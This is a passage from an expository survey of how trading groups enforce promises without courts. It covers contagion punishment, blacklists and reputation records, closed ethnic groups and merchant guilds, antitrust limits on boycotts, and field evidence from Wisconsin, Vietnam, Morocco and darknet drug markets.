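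Mistakes are a more serious difficulty. Kandori, quoted in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), objected that contagion punishes the innocent and that a little noise would destroy cooperation completely. Ellison replied that his milder version can survive small amounts of noise. However, the noise has to be small relative to the size of the group. If 1,000 traders each make one deal per period, and each makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 deals on average, somebody makes a mistake in about 63 per cent of periods.

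In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) study a form of contagion that tolerates some bad outcomes. They show that it is the best arrangement available in a large population, provided that partners never settle for an outcome when they could sustain another that both prefer. Even so, traders do worse as errors become more common or cheating more profitable, so this kind of enforcement suits small stakes better than large ones.

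### A few people who always cheat

Ellison also warned that contagion would fail if one "crazy" player always cheated. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no rule, contagion or otherwise, can sustain much cooperation in a large anonymous group if each member has even a small independent chance of being a committed cheat. This holds however patient the other members are.

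In a group of 10,000 traders where each has a 1 per cent chance of being a committed cheat, there will be about 100 of them, but there could easily be 95 or 108. If an ordinary trader cheats in every deal, the group looks exactly as it would with one more committed cheat. The others cannot react strongly to that difference, because 100 and 101 committed cheats are almost equally likely. His cheating therefore leaves the overall level of honesty almost unchanged. Every other ordinary trader can reason in the same way, so nearly all of them cheat.

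The working paper also gives an upper limit on what ordinary traders can earn. Suppose g and L are both 1, so that cheating an honest partner doubles a trader's gain and being cheated costs him as much as an honest deal would have brought. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of being a committed cheat, ordinary traders in a group of 1,000 can earn on average at most about 25 per cent of what they would earn under full cooperation. The limit falls to about 8 per cent in a group of 10,000 and 0.8 per cent in a group of a million.

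The harm to cooperation comes from uncertainty about how many committed cheats there are. If everyone knew that a group contained exactly 100, an ordinary trader who imitated them would eventually reveal himself as the 101st. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient traders could then cooperate.

One remedy is to split into smaller groups. Under simple contagion, a single committed cheat eventually ruins a group of patient traders. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of being one, a group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If the gains from trade rise in proportion to the size of the group, the best size is about 1 divided by the 1 per cent chance, or 100 members. Groups of 50 would do worse because they offer less trade, and groups of 200 because they are more likely to contain a committed cheat. Dixit's traders keep to their neighbours because news and repeat business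 become less likely with distance, but Sugaya and Wolitzky's would want a small group even if they were extremely patient.

### Names and blacklists

The traders described in earlier sections knew each other's names, so they could punish one member without punishing everyone. But *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that knowing names may not be enough to deter cheating. If 1,000 traders are paired at random each period, any two meet about once in a thousand periods, so neither cares much about losing the other's business. Third parties have to join in the punishment, and to do that they have to find out who cheated.

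If traders don't talk to each other, a trader learns from each deal only whether his partner cheated. The number of deals he needs to keep track of everyone grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group. In a large group, this takes so long that any punishment is too far off to deter a moderately patient cheat.

Traders can solve this problem by comparing lists, before each deal, of people they believe have cheated an honest trader. Each then refuses to cooperate with anyone on his list. A name spreads exponentially, so in a group of 1,000 it could reach everyone in tens of periods instead of about a thousand. Contagion spreads just as fast, but people learn from it only that somebody has cheated, and not who it was.

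This simple scheme fails if a large part of the group is committed cheats. That is unlikely, but even a remote fear of it might make the scheme fail. Sugaya and Wolitzky also give a more complicated version without this weakness, in which reporting honestly is in everyone's interest. The partners in Ali and Miller's model had less reason to be honest with each other because they already worked as hard as the threat of punishment could sustain, which left no room to reward honesty.

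A blacklist becomes harder to use as the group grows, because traders must pass on information about a substantial share of the members. Two dealers in a club of 2,000 might do this in conversation, but in a market of a million they would need a record kept by someone else, such as the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model.

Somebody has to pay for such a record. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) finds that voluntary contributions to a public good fail in large populations if some people never contribute, even when members can be identified and rewarded with money individually. A record that anyone can read for free could therefore go unfunded, which is a reason to charge members a subscription or readers a fee.

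### What a record has to show

The size of the group stops mattering when traders have suitable records. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) models a population so large that nobody expects to meet the same partner twice. People constantly enter and leave, and each trader sees only his current partner's record.

The simplest record lists only what a trader himself has done. It can fail because it does not distinguish cheating an honest partner from cheating a known cheat to punish him. Let g be what a trader gains by cheating an honest partner, L what he loses if he is cheated and does not cheat back, and P what a bad mark costs him in future business. P must be at least g to deter him from cheating honest partners. But P must be no more than L if he is supposed to punish cheats, or he would rather be cheated than take the mark. Both conditions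 can hold only if g is no larger than L. If g is 3 and L is 2, any mark that deters cheating also deters punishing cheats.

If records contain errors, cooperation isn't guaranteed even when L is larger than g. Clark and colleagues find that either L must exceed g by a wide enough margin or g must be fairly small. If cooperation depends on the wide margin, some traders must also cooperate with everyone for a time, including known cheats, to keep too many people from ending up in permanently bad standing.

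One solution is to also record what the partner did. If the record shows that both sides cheated, the trader keeps his good standing because others can see he was dealing with a cheat. Clark and colleagues prove that this small addition is enough to support full cooperation when people expect to stay in the market for a long time and errors are rare. Airbnb comes close to this, because users can look up what a person's past partners said about others, but eBay and Amazon Marketplace do not offer this information.

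Most traders have an easier solution: they can refuse to deal. A trader who expects an honest partner has no reason to refuse a profitable deal, so the record doesn't need to show whether a refusal was justified. Clark and colleagues show that a record of a person's own conduct is enough where people can refuse. This is why a simple list of defaulters could work in London and in the diamond trade, where traders usually punished defaulters by no longer doing business with them. The more pessimistic theorems concern anonymous traders or people who have to deal with whomever they meet, so they apply less to these markets.

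*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) finds that seeing how a partner behaved in just two past deals can be enough to sustain cooperation, even without lasting partnerships. But Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that cooperation fails in this type of model if g is larger than L and some people always cheat.

A more detailed record can make the punishment less effective. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see exactly what a borrower did in each of the last few periods, say five. A borrower whose only default was five periods ago will have a clean record next period if he repays now. He has as much reason to repay as anyone else, so lenders lend to him. That shortens the punishment to four periods, and the same reasoning then shortens it to three, two, one and none. If lenders see only whether he has defaulted at some point in the last five periods, they cannot tell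 when his default is about to drop off the record, and the punishment still works.

Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who can influence what their own records contain. In Pei's 2024 draft, players choose which evidence of their past actions to disclose. If they expect to stay in the market for a middling length of time, they can sustain some cooperation when g is larger than L but none when L is larger than g. The reverse is true when nobody can hide anything. Staying longer does not always help. A platform that lets sellers remove bad reviews may therefore need different rules from one that doesn't.

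*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) reduces the record to a single yes-or-no mark. Each person deals with others twice, once when young and once when old, and only the second partner sees the mark. The model also shows how the mark sorts different types of people.

### Evidence from villages and websites

Field studies support the idea that information matters, though few vary the size of the group directly. In one study that Wolitzky reviews, Miguel and Gugerty found that ethnically diverse areas of western Kenya had worse-funded primary schools and worse-maintained wells. School committee minutes there also recorded fewer sanctions and less verbal pressure against parents who had not paid their fees. Miguel and Gugerty argue that news and mutual favours pass easily within an ethnic group but not between groups. If so, ethnic divisions can make this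 kind of enforcement fail even in a small village.

A laboratory experiment in Kampala helps to distinguish fear of punishment from fondness for one's own group. Habyarimana and colleagues asked people to share money with a recipient who had no say in the division. People were equally generous to everyone when recipients could not see who was giving, but gave substantially more to members of their own ethnic group when recipients could see them. The experiment did not let recipients retaliate later, so it is evidence for fear of punishment only if people were as cautious in the laboratory as they are in everyday life.

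Karlan and colleagues studied informal loans in two shantytowns in Lima, each with several hundred residents. They asked people to name up to ten others they spent the most time with, and the friends they had borrowed from in the past twelve months. In their model, friends can vouch for a borrower, but only up to the value of the weakest relationship in the chain. Suppose a borrower's friendship with the lender is worth 30, and they have a mutual friend whose friendship with the borrower is worth 50 and with the lender 20. The borrower can credibly promise to repay 30 + 20 = 50. If he owed more, he would be better off defaulting, because he would lose the friendship worth 30 but could keep the one worth 50 by paying the mutual friend 20 to make up for losing the lender.

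The survey results matched some of the model's finer predictions. Direct and indirect ties mattered about equally for borrowing, and a chain's value depended largely on its weakest relationship. These results are good evidence that third parties can support a promise, but they also suggest that personal ties enforce promises less well through long chains of acquaintances, which are likely to contain at least one weak link.

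Online services show what a record can do without such a chain. Clark and colleagues cite strong evidence that ratings on the large platforms affect people's chances of finding future partners. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested the effect of a record directly on a website where members around the world do services for each other for free. They created new profiles that differed only in their history of serving others and sent many requests from them. Members were more likely to help the profiles with a record of helping. Strangers on different continents therefore acted on a record alone, but they were deciding whether to do a favour, not whether to hand over goods that the other person could steal.

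## Whether the group must be closed, and who pays for that

Members of the website that van Apeldoorn and Schram studied did favours for strangers on other continents, but most of the trading groups described so far were careful about whom they let in. London's brokers spent about forty years trying to control who traded among them, and New York's diamond dealers vet every applicant. Some scholars think a group's threats work only if it is closed, while others think members close a group mainly to keep out competitors.

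### Entry, exit and re-entry

People often call a group closed if it is hard to join, if members lose a lot by leaving, or if it is hard to rejoin under another name. Only the last two directly affect a trader's honesty. A cheat loses what he would lose by leaving the group, unless he can return under a new name and lose less.

The overseas agent in Palermo could gain 10 by cheating but would lose 18 if he were expelled. If everyone recognizes him, the merchants can admit any newcomer free of charge and still deter the agent from cheating.

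A barrier to entry is useful when members can easily take new names. Suppose the group charges every new name a joining fee of 12. A cheat who steals 10 and comes back under another name has to pay 12, so he does better to stay honest. Honest newcomers have to pay the 12 too. The fee deters a member only because he would have to pay it again to rejoin. It doesn't raise his exit cost, since he can't recover the money by staying. A stake does raise it, because he forfeits the money only if he cheats.

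A barrier can also raise the exit cost by making membership more profitable. If open competition leaves the agent earning 1 per period more than he could elsewhere, expulsion costs him 9, which is too little to stop him from stealing. If the group keeps rivals out and this monopoly raises his extra earnings to 1.5, expulsion costs him 13.5 and he stays honest. But the merchants who hire him pay the additional 0.5, and the rivals lose work they would have done for less.

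### Shared descent as a lasting name

In 1969 the economist Janet Landa, then a doctoral student, studied the dealers who bought rubber from small growers in West Malaysia. She wondered why Chinese middlemen from one dialect group, the Hokkien, dominated the trade (Eggertsson 2017, reviewing her collected essays).

Seventeen of the 19 dealers she surveyed in the district of Pontian were Hokkien. She drew them from the Chinese members of the local dealers' association, so the figure shows that Hokkiens dominated the Chinese part of the trade. All nine of the district's town dealers were Chinese, as were at least 30 of its 40 or so village dealers. People who knew the trade told her that six clans dominated the Hokkien group.

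Landa (1981) presented such a group as an alternative to contract law. In a later summary, Landa (2017) calls it an informal, low-cost organisation that provides "club goods", benefits for members only, such as contract enforcement. A dealer can tell from shared descent who is bound by the group's code of conduct. He can recognise a fellow Hokkien by his speech, and can ask about his clan and relatives. A cheat can rename his firm, but he cannot easily change his dialect and family. Descent therefore gives the group persistent identities without a register or a joining fee.

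It also shuts out people who would have kept their promises. A Malay dealer could pay a fee if the group charged one, but he could not become Hokkien. This hurts him and any growers who would have got a better price from him.

Landa's evidence is clearer about who traded than why. Hokkien dealers also shared news of prices, gave each other credit and helped each other settle debts. These advantages could explain their success even if enforcement mattered little, although they would also have given a dealer more to lose by leaving the group. Her questionnaire listed suing among the ways a dealer might deal with a bad debt, so going to court was at least a possibility.

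Menkhoff and Labig later studied 23 Chinese businessmen in Singapore who traded overseas, and found that they relied more on friends and outsiders than on relatives. This is evidence against a strict rule of trading with kin, but weaker evidence against Landa's broader claim, because a friend may still belong to the same dialect group.

### Merchant guilds as monopolies

Merchant guilds in medieval Europe were also closed groups whose members had many ties to one another. Sheilagh Ogilvie's *Institutions and European Trade* describes a guild in the Dutch city of Tiel whose members, in 1024, were holding drinking sessions that started at dawn. Merchants from Lucca who traded in Bruges had to pay fines for missing mass. At such gatherings, members could hear about each other's conduct and put pressure on anyone who broke the rules.

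Ogilvie accepts that guilds had these powers, but argues that members used them mainly to enrich themselves. Rulers gave guilds the sole right to trade in certain goods or places in return for a share of the profits. Guilds barred women, Jews, immigrants, peasants and the poor. A group that wanted only to exclude cheats would have had no obvious reason to turn away an honest widow with a good business.

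Guilds could also be very expensive to join. In the sixteenth century, the grocers' guild of Paris charged a trained employee about nine years' wages to become a master, according to Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds*. This suggests that membership was valuable, but it does not show why. A high fee would have both kept out competitors and stopped an expelled member from buying his way back in.

Changes in guild privileges provide a better test. Ogilvie finds that trade shrank when a guild gained exclusive rights and grew when it lost them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if closure mainly made trade safer. After 1370 the German Hansa, a league of merchant guilds, won exclusive rights over the Skåne fairs in what is now southern Sweden. English and Dutch merchants participated less, the fairs contracted and the range of goods narrowed. When the Norwegian crown began to reduce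 the Hansa's privileges in Bergen after 1440, Dutch merchants arrived and trade expanded. Legal trade also grew greatly in several Spanish American colonies after their merchant guilds lost their monopoly in 1778.

Other conditions may have changed at the same time, and Ogilvie acknowledges that the records offer only occasional snapshots. Still, the cases are consistent across different places and centuries, which makes them good evidence that guild monopolies restricted trade. We can't learn from them how well members kept their promises to each other.

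Guild members could also act together against outsiders. In 1162 a thousand members of the Pisan merchant guild in Constantinople attacked about three hundred Genoese merchants. The fighting lasted two days and led to the looting of goods worth 30,000 bezants (Byzantine gold coins).

### Protection against rulers

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) give a more favourable account of guilds. They argue that merchants needed protection from the rulers of the cities where they traded. A ruler could promise foreign merchants safety and then seize their goods, or fail to protect them from thieves.

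Suppose 100 merchants each pay a ruler 1 a year in tax, and he could seize goods worth 20 from one of them. If only the victim leaves, the ruler loses future tax worth 9 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so he takes the goods. If all the merchants leave, he loses 900. But a merchant who stays during an embargo may get excellent terms, since his competitors have gone. In this account, merchants therefore needed an organisation that could call an embargo and make its members obey it.

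Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree about the last step. They find that a guild needed to be able to restrict membership but did not need to discipline its own members. If new merchants could take the places of those who left, the ruler in the example would lose much less than 900. This gives a group a reason to restrict membership that is unrelated to overcharging customers.

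Ogilvie replies that rulers readily guaranteed the safety of merchants who belonged to no guild, and that guild members often sought extra guarantees as individuals. She also notes that the most successful trading centres protected all merchants rather than selling protection to favoured groups. Amsterdam barred merchant guilds, yet became the greatest trading city in Europe.

The argument about embargoes also concerns merchants trading abroad, while most merchant guilds were local associations with privileges from their own rulers. Ogilvie and a co-author explain these local guilds by collusion between merchants and rulers, and conclude that guilds used their social ties for both harmful and beneficial ends. In *Merchant Guilds, Taxation and Social Capital*, Dessi and Piccolo (2015) try to reconcile the two accounts. In their model, a guild's monopoly and its members' ties reinforce each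 other and help merchants and rulers cooperate. If they are right, merchants might have found it hard to get a guild's protection without its monopoly. But Amsterdam's success suggests that a strong city could protect merchants without a guild or a monopoly.

### When a boycott breaks the law

A group can use a boycott to punish a trader who does not pay his debts, or one who charges lower prices. Richman argues that American antitrust law, which protects competition, makes it hard to permit the first kind of boycott and forbid the second. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that competitors may not agree to refuse to deal with someone. It has usually treated such agreements as illegal "per se", so judges do not weigh the reasons for them. In 1998, however, it said that this rule applies only to certain group boycotts.

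In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), a group of manufacturers refused to sell to shops that also bought copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said it would have done so even if copying had been unlawful in every state. By that reasoning, diamond dealers could not defend a boycott by showing that its target had broken a contract. In an earlier case, the Court ruled that lumber retailers had broken the law merely by circulating a list of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers, and the photographs posted by the diamond club serve a similar purpose.

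The club could reply that its members have made no agreement, since its by-laws let them trade with an expelled dealer. But the Court has sometimes inferred an agreement from what competitors did. In a 1939 case, a cinema operator had sent its demands to eight film distributors in a single letter naming all eight, and all of them had accepted. Each would have risked a substantial loss by accepting alone, so the Court concluded that they had an agreement. Richman thinks a court could reason the same way about dealers who turn down profitable business with an expelled member.

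This makes the motive for joining a boycott legally important. In Greif's model, each merchant turns away a known cheat because he would cost more to hire, so the merchants do not need an agreement. Richman's dealers also have a selfish motive, since trading with an expelled member would damage their own reputations, but this motive depends on what the other dealers would think.

Excluding someone from the club could be illegal. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, because its membership rules kept rival papers from getting its news. Membership in the diamond club is similarly valuable. A dealer who would lose more by expulsion has a stronger reason not to cheat, but a court also has more reason to examine the expulsion.

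Richman wants judges to allow a "court failure" defence. A group would have to show that ordinary courts could not enforce its members' contracts, and judges would weigh the benefits of the boycott against the harm to competition. They should also consider alternatives, such as whether one large firm could employ the brokers and supervise them closely, as mining companies do with their workers. This test would help a club that expels thieves more than one that expels a member for publishing prices, as the New York club did with Rapaport.

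The law allows competitors to share some information about customers. In 1925 the US Supreme Court let cement manufacturers investigate and report fraudulent contracts, and lower courts have allowed firms to exchange credit histories if each firm decides for itself how to deal with the customer. Sharing a record is therefore easier to defend than agreeing not to trade with someone.

### Hiring outsiders in Genoa

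Greif uses Genoa to show that a closed group can miss chances to hire outsiders. Genoese merchants, he argues, expected only the victim to punish a cheat. They therefore had to pay their agents more than the Maghribis did, but hiring an outsider cost them no more than hiring a fellow citizen.

At the wages calculated earlier, a Maghribi merchant pays 2.6 to keep a fellow member honest and about 6.0 to keep an outsider honest, so he hires an outsider only if the outsider earns him at least 3.4 more per period. A Genoese merchant pays 7.3 for either, if his trade is profitable enough to cover that wage. Suppose trade opens up in a distant port where a local agent would bring in 2 more than a man sent from home. The Genoese merchant hires the local agent, but the Maghribi merchant doesn't, because the extra 2 wouldn't cover the extra 3.4 in wages.

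The Genoese also have more to gain from legal institutions. If a court could reduce the gain from cheating from 10 to 5, the wage needed in Genoa would fall from 7.3 to 3.8, compared with a fall from 2.6 to 1.7 among the Maghribis. This fits Greif's claim that Genoese merchants developed formal contracts and courts because they could not rely on each other to punish cheats. In this account, a group that can easily enforce promises among its own members has less reason to develop the institutions it would need to trade with outsiders.

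Greif explains the difference by culture, describing the Maghribis as collectivist and the Genoese as individualist. Edwards and Ogilvie reject this, arguing that the Maghribis also relied on courts and that European merchants also used gossip. The rough counts of outsiders reported earlier favour Greif.

Even if the difference was real, politics, rather than culture, could explain it. Genoa was a self-governing city whose merchants could shape its courts, while the Maghribis were a religious minority living under other people's rulers. A group that cannot build its own state has reason to rely on its members, whatever they believe about the individual and society. Separating the two explanations would require comparing groups with similar political power but different beliefs.

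### Cheap to start, costly to extend

Li (2003), in *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance*, explains why closed trade might suit one stage of growth and hinder the next. Partners in a long relationship can respond to conduct they both observe, even if neither could prove it to an outsider. Trade under general rules requires evidence that a third party can check. According to lecture slides by Kawai, rules are expensive to establish, so relationships cost less on average when a trader has few partners. As the trader adds partners, each new one costs more to monitor than the last, and rules eventually become cheaper.

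Suppose the first partner costs 1 to monitor, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, while rules cost 100 to set up and 2 for each partner. With ten partners, relationships cost 55 and rules cost 120. Rules become cheaper at sixteen partners, and with thirty they cost 160 while relationships cost 465. Dixit's argument about large communities also depends on the fixed cost of courts, but Li's adds that each new relationship costs more than the last.

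Li uses this argument to explain both the rapid growth of East Asian economies and the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. *The transition from relation-based to rule-based governance in East Asia* also finds that relationships helped China, South Korea and Taiwan grow quickly. Many other things affected growth in these countries, so their history illustrates the argument but doesn't test it well.

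The change to rules may also come late because the people who would have to pay for it are often content with what they have. A trader with ten reliable partners pays 55 and does not want to pay 120, even if open trade would greatly benefit newcomers. If he also earns monopoly profits, he has another reason to keep the group closed.

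## Whether private enforcement needs courts in the background

Nearly all the traders described so far had access to courts. The Maghribis used judges to register contracts and settle estates, and Amsterdam's speculators bet on the price of shares whose ownership the Court of Holland protected. Scholars disagree about how much these courts contributed to private enforcement.

One view is that private enforcement replaces courts, because traders who can punish a cheat themselves don't need a judge. Another is that it works only because traders could go to court instead, so they settle disputes on roughly the terms a judge would impose. Courts and private sanctions may also make each other more effective.

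Comparing places with good and bad courts is more useful here than counting lawsuits. Lawsuits are rare when people don't need the courts, but also when debtors fear the courts enough to pay, so their number can't show which view is right. If private enforcement replaces courts, suppliers should still give credit where no judge would help them collect. If it depends on courts, suppliers in those places should demand cash. If the two strengthen each other, belonging to a business network should increase a firm's credit more where courts work well than where they don't.

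In theory, a better court could either help or harm private enforcement. Suppose the overseas agent in Palermo can steal 10, a partial boycott would cost him 7, and a court would recover 4 on average. Neither would deter him alone, but together they would. But a new court might also make outsiders willing to hire him. Outside work paying 1 per period would cut his loss from a full boycott from 18 to 9, and he would start to cheat unless the court could recover at least 1 of the 10 he steals.

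### Firms that seldom used their legal rights

In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) tried to explain why firms with good courts available hardly used them. He interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Only five of the 12 purchasing agents had ever been in a contract dispute in which both sides had lawyers, and none had been in a case that went through a trial.

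Many firms did not make sure they had a contract. A buyer would send an order with his terms printed on the back, the seller would reply on a form with different terms, and a clerk would file both without reading the small print. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from four years and found that, in each year, about 60 to 75 per cent had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

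Buyers also assumed they could cancel orders. By law, a buyer who cancelled owed the seller his expenses so far and his lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel.

None of this proves that the law was irrelevant. Macaulay noted that it can affect a negotiation even if nobody mentions it, since demanding a right is different from begging for a favour. Agreements that the courts would probably not have enforced provide better evidence. In Wisconsin, these included contracts to supply however much of an item a customer turned out to need. Seven people, including three company lawyers who already knew the law, told Macaulay that their firms regularly used such contracts. None of them thought the lack of a legal sanction made any difference.

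These firms had other reasons to keep their word. Salesmen and purchasing agents might have dealt with each other for up to 25 years. Some buyers sent a supplier's top managers report cards on its performance. A firm that paid late risked a bad report from a credit-rating service.

Firms were more likely to sue once a relationship was over. The most common contract cases to reach the appeal courts came from dealers whose manufacturer had cancelled their franchise. A car dealer who lost his franchise still had to pay the lease on his showroom, and tools for servicing Plymouths were no use for other makes. He had no future business with the manufacturer to protect, so he had little to lose by suing.

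Macaulay's study therefore supports the view that traders can keep particular promises without the law. It cannot show how they would behave if there were no courts, because a firm that relied on a handshake for one deal could still sue over others.

### What a court adds to an arbitrator's award

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, someone who wins a private arbitration in the United States can ask a court to confirm the award. The judge does not hear the dispute again, and can refuse only on narrow grounds such as fraud or an arbitrator's bias. Once confirmed, the award has the force of a court judgment, so officials can seize the loser's property. A court will also halt a lawsuit over a dispute the parties agreed to arbitrate, which stops the loser from seeking a friendlier judge.

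Courts help most against people who no longer fear expulsion. The diamond dealer with two years left before retirement would lose future profits worth $171,000 by stealing a parcel worth $500,000. If a court could also take his $400,000 house, he would lose $571,000 and do better to stay honest. But if he rents his home and flies abroad with the stones, the court's power would not deter him.

Bernstein reported that winners at the New York diamond club rarely needed a court to confirm their arbitration awards. Richman argues that confirmation would be futile, because dealers set up their own system where the courts had failed. Either could explain why few winners go to court. To choose between them, it would help to have a record of which losers had property a court could seize, and whether they paid sooner than the others.

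Richman uses the same reasoning to explain when merchants prefer private systems in general. Merchants can have judges who are faster, cheaper and more expert than the courts without using private punishment, by writing arbitration into their contracts and letting the courts enforce the awards. So these advantages, which many scholars give as the reason merchants leave the courts, don't explain why merchants use private punishment. Private punishment also keeps out newcomers. It works only on people who value their good name within the group, so an honest newcomer without a reputation cannot make a believable promise. Established merchants then face less competition and can fix prices more easily.

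Richman therefore expects merchants to enforce their own judgments only where they lose more from the courts' weakness at catching cheats than from keeping newcomers out. This would explain why such systems are rare, and why most of the older ones disappeared once public courts became reliable. He also found diamond dealers in Mumbai who had no formal arbitration. A merchant told him in 2008 that dealers who could not settle a disagreement would ask a senior, respected person in the trade to decide it, so it is very unlikely that those dealers avoided the courts to get better judging procedures.

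The cotton trade fits this argument less well. Its exchanges also expel members who ignore an arbitration award, even though a court could probably make those members pay.

### Credit without courts in Vietnam

Private firms multiplied in Vietnam after the economic reforms of 1986, long before they had courts they could use. For *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, McMillan and Woodruff (1999) surveyed 259 manufacturers outside the state sector in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997. Ninety-one per cent of the managers said that a court could not enforce a contract with a customer. More than half of the Russian and Ukrainian firms in a 1997 survey said that their courts could.

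McMillan and Woodruff measured trust by trade credit, the share of a bill that a customer pays after delivery. This share averaged 38 per cent across 224 customer relationships. Customers paid the whole bill after delivery in 21 per cent of the relationships and paid none of it after delivery in 47 per cent. Many manufacturers therefore lent without a court to help them, which is strong evidence against the view that private enforcement always depends on courts. However, the sample came from members of a chamber of commerce, who were probably more successful than average, and the survey cannot show how much more they would have lent if the courts had worked.

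Manufacturers gave more credit to customers who would find it hard to replace them. If a manufacturer's main competitor was within a kilometre, its customers received about 13 percentage points less credit. Customers who had bought from a manufacturer for two years received about 14 percentage points more than new ones. We would expect both results if customers paid their bills to avoid losing that particular supplier.

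A manufacturer also gave 10 to 20 points more credit to a customer it had first heard about through its business network, and about 20 points more if it talked to the customer's other suppliers at least once a month. The second effect appeared only among small firms, perhaps because a large firm's own refusal to sell is a serious enough threat. Neither hearing about a customer from a relative nor belonging to a trade association that offered arbitration or information about trading partners led to more credit.

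Such contacts could show a manufacturer which customers were reliable, or let it spread the word about those who did not pay. McMillan and Woodruff tried to separate these two benefits by looking at how long the effects lasted. Manufacturers that had visited a customer before the first sale gave 10 points more credit after one year but only 1 point more after three, perhaps because those that had not visited had by then learned the same things from experience. The effect of business networks did not fade, so McMillan and Woodruff concluded that networks also helped to punish defaulters.

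This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Monthly conversations also bring fresh news, such as a customer's money troubles, which would be useful however long the relationship had lasted. McMillan and Woodruff also acknowledge that a firm that has already lent a lot has more reason to ask around.

Their companion paper, *Dispute Prevention without Courts in Vietnam* (1999), suggests that punishment was fairly mild. Firms were often willing to renegotiate after a customer broke an agreement, and only occasionally turned to community sanctions. They put more effort into choosing partners. Newswise reports that managers met regularly in teahouses and bars to exchange information.

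In the survey, only 29 per cent of managers said they would switch to an unfamiliar firm that offered an input for 10 per cent less than their current supplier. Another 53 per cent would have bought from both, and 19 per cent would have refused the offer. Some of those who refused may have been right to distrust the newcomer, but others would have turned down a better deal out of caution.

### Reputation without a boycott in Morocco

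Moroccan industrialists also had poor courts, and they belonged to a small elite whose members often met socially. Ferrali (2012), in *The Maghribi Industrialists*, expected such a group to punish cheats together. He interviewed 33 manufacturers about their business between independence in 1956 and the economic reforms that began in 1982. Most had worked for large, successful firms, and they were recalling events from decades earlier.

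Ninety-one per cent of the manufacturers had dealt with late payment, and 61 per cent with customers who never paid. The manufacturers usually tried to work things out with the customer and seldom went to court. One manufacturer who did sue was still appealing 15 years later, when he found that the debtor had disappeared.

The manufacturers cared a great deal about reputation, and 93 per cent looked for information about customers before dealing with them. But none described taking part in collective punishment. They told others about a default only if it was serious and someone asked. One pointed out that ruining a debtor's name would reduce his sales and make him less able to repay. *Social interactions and contract enforcement in the postcolonial Arab world* (Ferrali and Mejia, 2024) likewise reports that the Moroccan elite were reluctant to use their social connections against people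 who broke contracts.

Ferrali concludes that reputation helped manufacturers choose partners but was not a means of punishing them. This distinction may not matter much to a cheat. If the next five suppliers ask about him and learn that he did not pay, he loses their business whether or not they mean to punish him. In Greif's model too, merchants avoid a cheat for their own benefit. But a cheat in Morocco had a good chance of escaping this loss, because one supplier might warn against him while another, whom he had paid, recommended him. And nobody bothered to report short delays, so concern for their reputation gave customers little reason to pay on time.

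After the reforms, new firms entered the market and imports became easier. Manufacturers no longer knew everyone they dealt with and disputes became more frequent, but the courts had not improved. Morocco's experience suggests that bad courts are not enough to produce a private order. Traders also need a way to find out about each other, and in Morocco this became harder just when they needed it more. *Enforcing Contracts in Dysfunctional Legal Systems*, a reply to an article by McMillan and Woodruff, puts forward a different view, that a private order will develop when the public one is dysfunctional.

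Chaudhry's survey of surgical instrument makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, offers some support for the idea that courts and private enforcement work well together. Suppliers there were more likely to offer credit if they believed formal enforcement was effective, and also if they took part in business networks. This counts against the idea that firms stop relying on one as soon as they have the other. It does not by itself show that either makes the other more effective. To show that, the survey would need to find that networks increased credit more among suppliers who trusted the courts than among those who did not.

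### Trade that no court will protect

Lenders to foreign governments once had no court to turn to, because sovereign states were immune from lawsuits. Gulati and Weidemaier note in *Commerce Without Law* that lawyers wrote extensive contracts for these loans anyway. One possible reason is that a written promise lets other lenders see whether a government has broken it. Gulati and Weidemaier also suggest that a dominant stock exchange, such as London's, may have helped enforce the loans, much as De Beers supported private enforcement among diamond dealers.

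Illegal trade is a harder test, since a drug dealer who went to court would be confessing to a crime. Richman cites criminal networks as an example of people who enforce their own agreements for this reason. Online, buyers and sellers also hide their names and never meet, so they cannot exchange drugs for cash on the spot or threaten each other in person.

Silk Road, a website that opened in 2011, relied on ratings and escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. The buyer paid the site in bitcoin, and the site normally released the money once he confirmed delivery. He could then rate the seller. Good ratings made a seller's pseudonym valuable, so he had something to lose by cheating even though nobody knew who he was. The FBI, which closed the site in 2013, counted about 1.2 million completed sales. Strangers can evidently trade on a large scale without legal protection,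 although some of those buyers were surely cheated.

But escrow meant everyone had to trust the site's operators. Suppose customers spend 100 a week, the operators keep 5 of it as commission, and payments stay in escrow for two weeks. The operators then hold 200 at any time. With a weekly discount factor of 0.98, their future commission is worth 245, so they gain more by staying honest. If they come to fear a police raid and the factor falls to 0.97, their future commission is worth only about 162, and they gain more by taking the money and disappearing.

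In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest drug markets, did this, reportedly taking bitcoin worth about $12 million. A boycott could not hurt them, because they had no intention of trading again under that name, and their victims could hardly sue. Like the mafioso Peppe, they had been worth trusting only while they valued their future fees enough not to steal.

One remedy is to give the operators less to steal. Some markets offered payments that needed the approval of any two of the buyer, the seller and the site. The operators could still settle a dispute by siding with one of the traders. They could not take the money alone, but they could collude with a dishonest seller.

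### Protection against theft and violence

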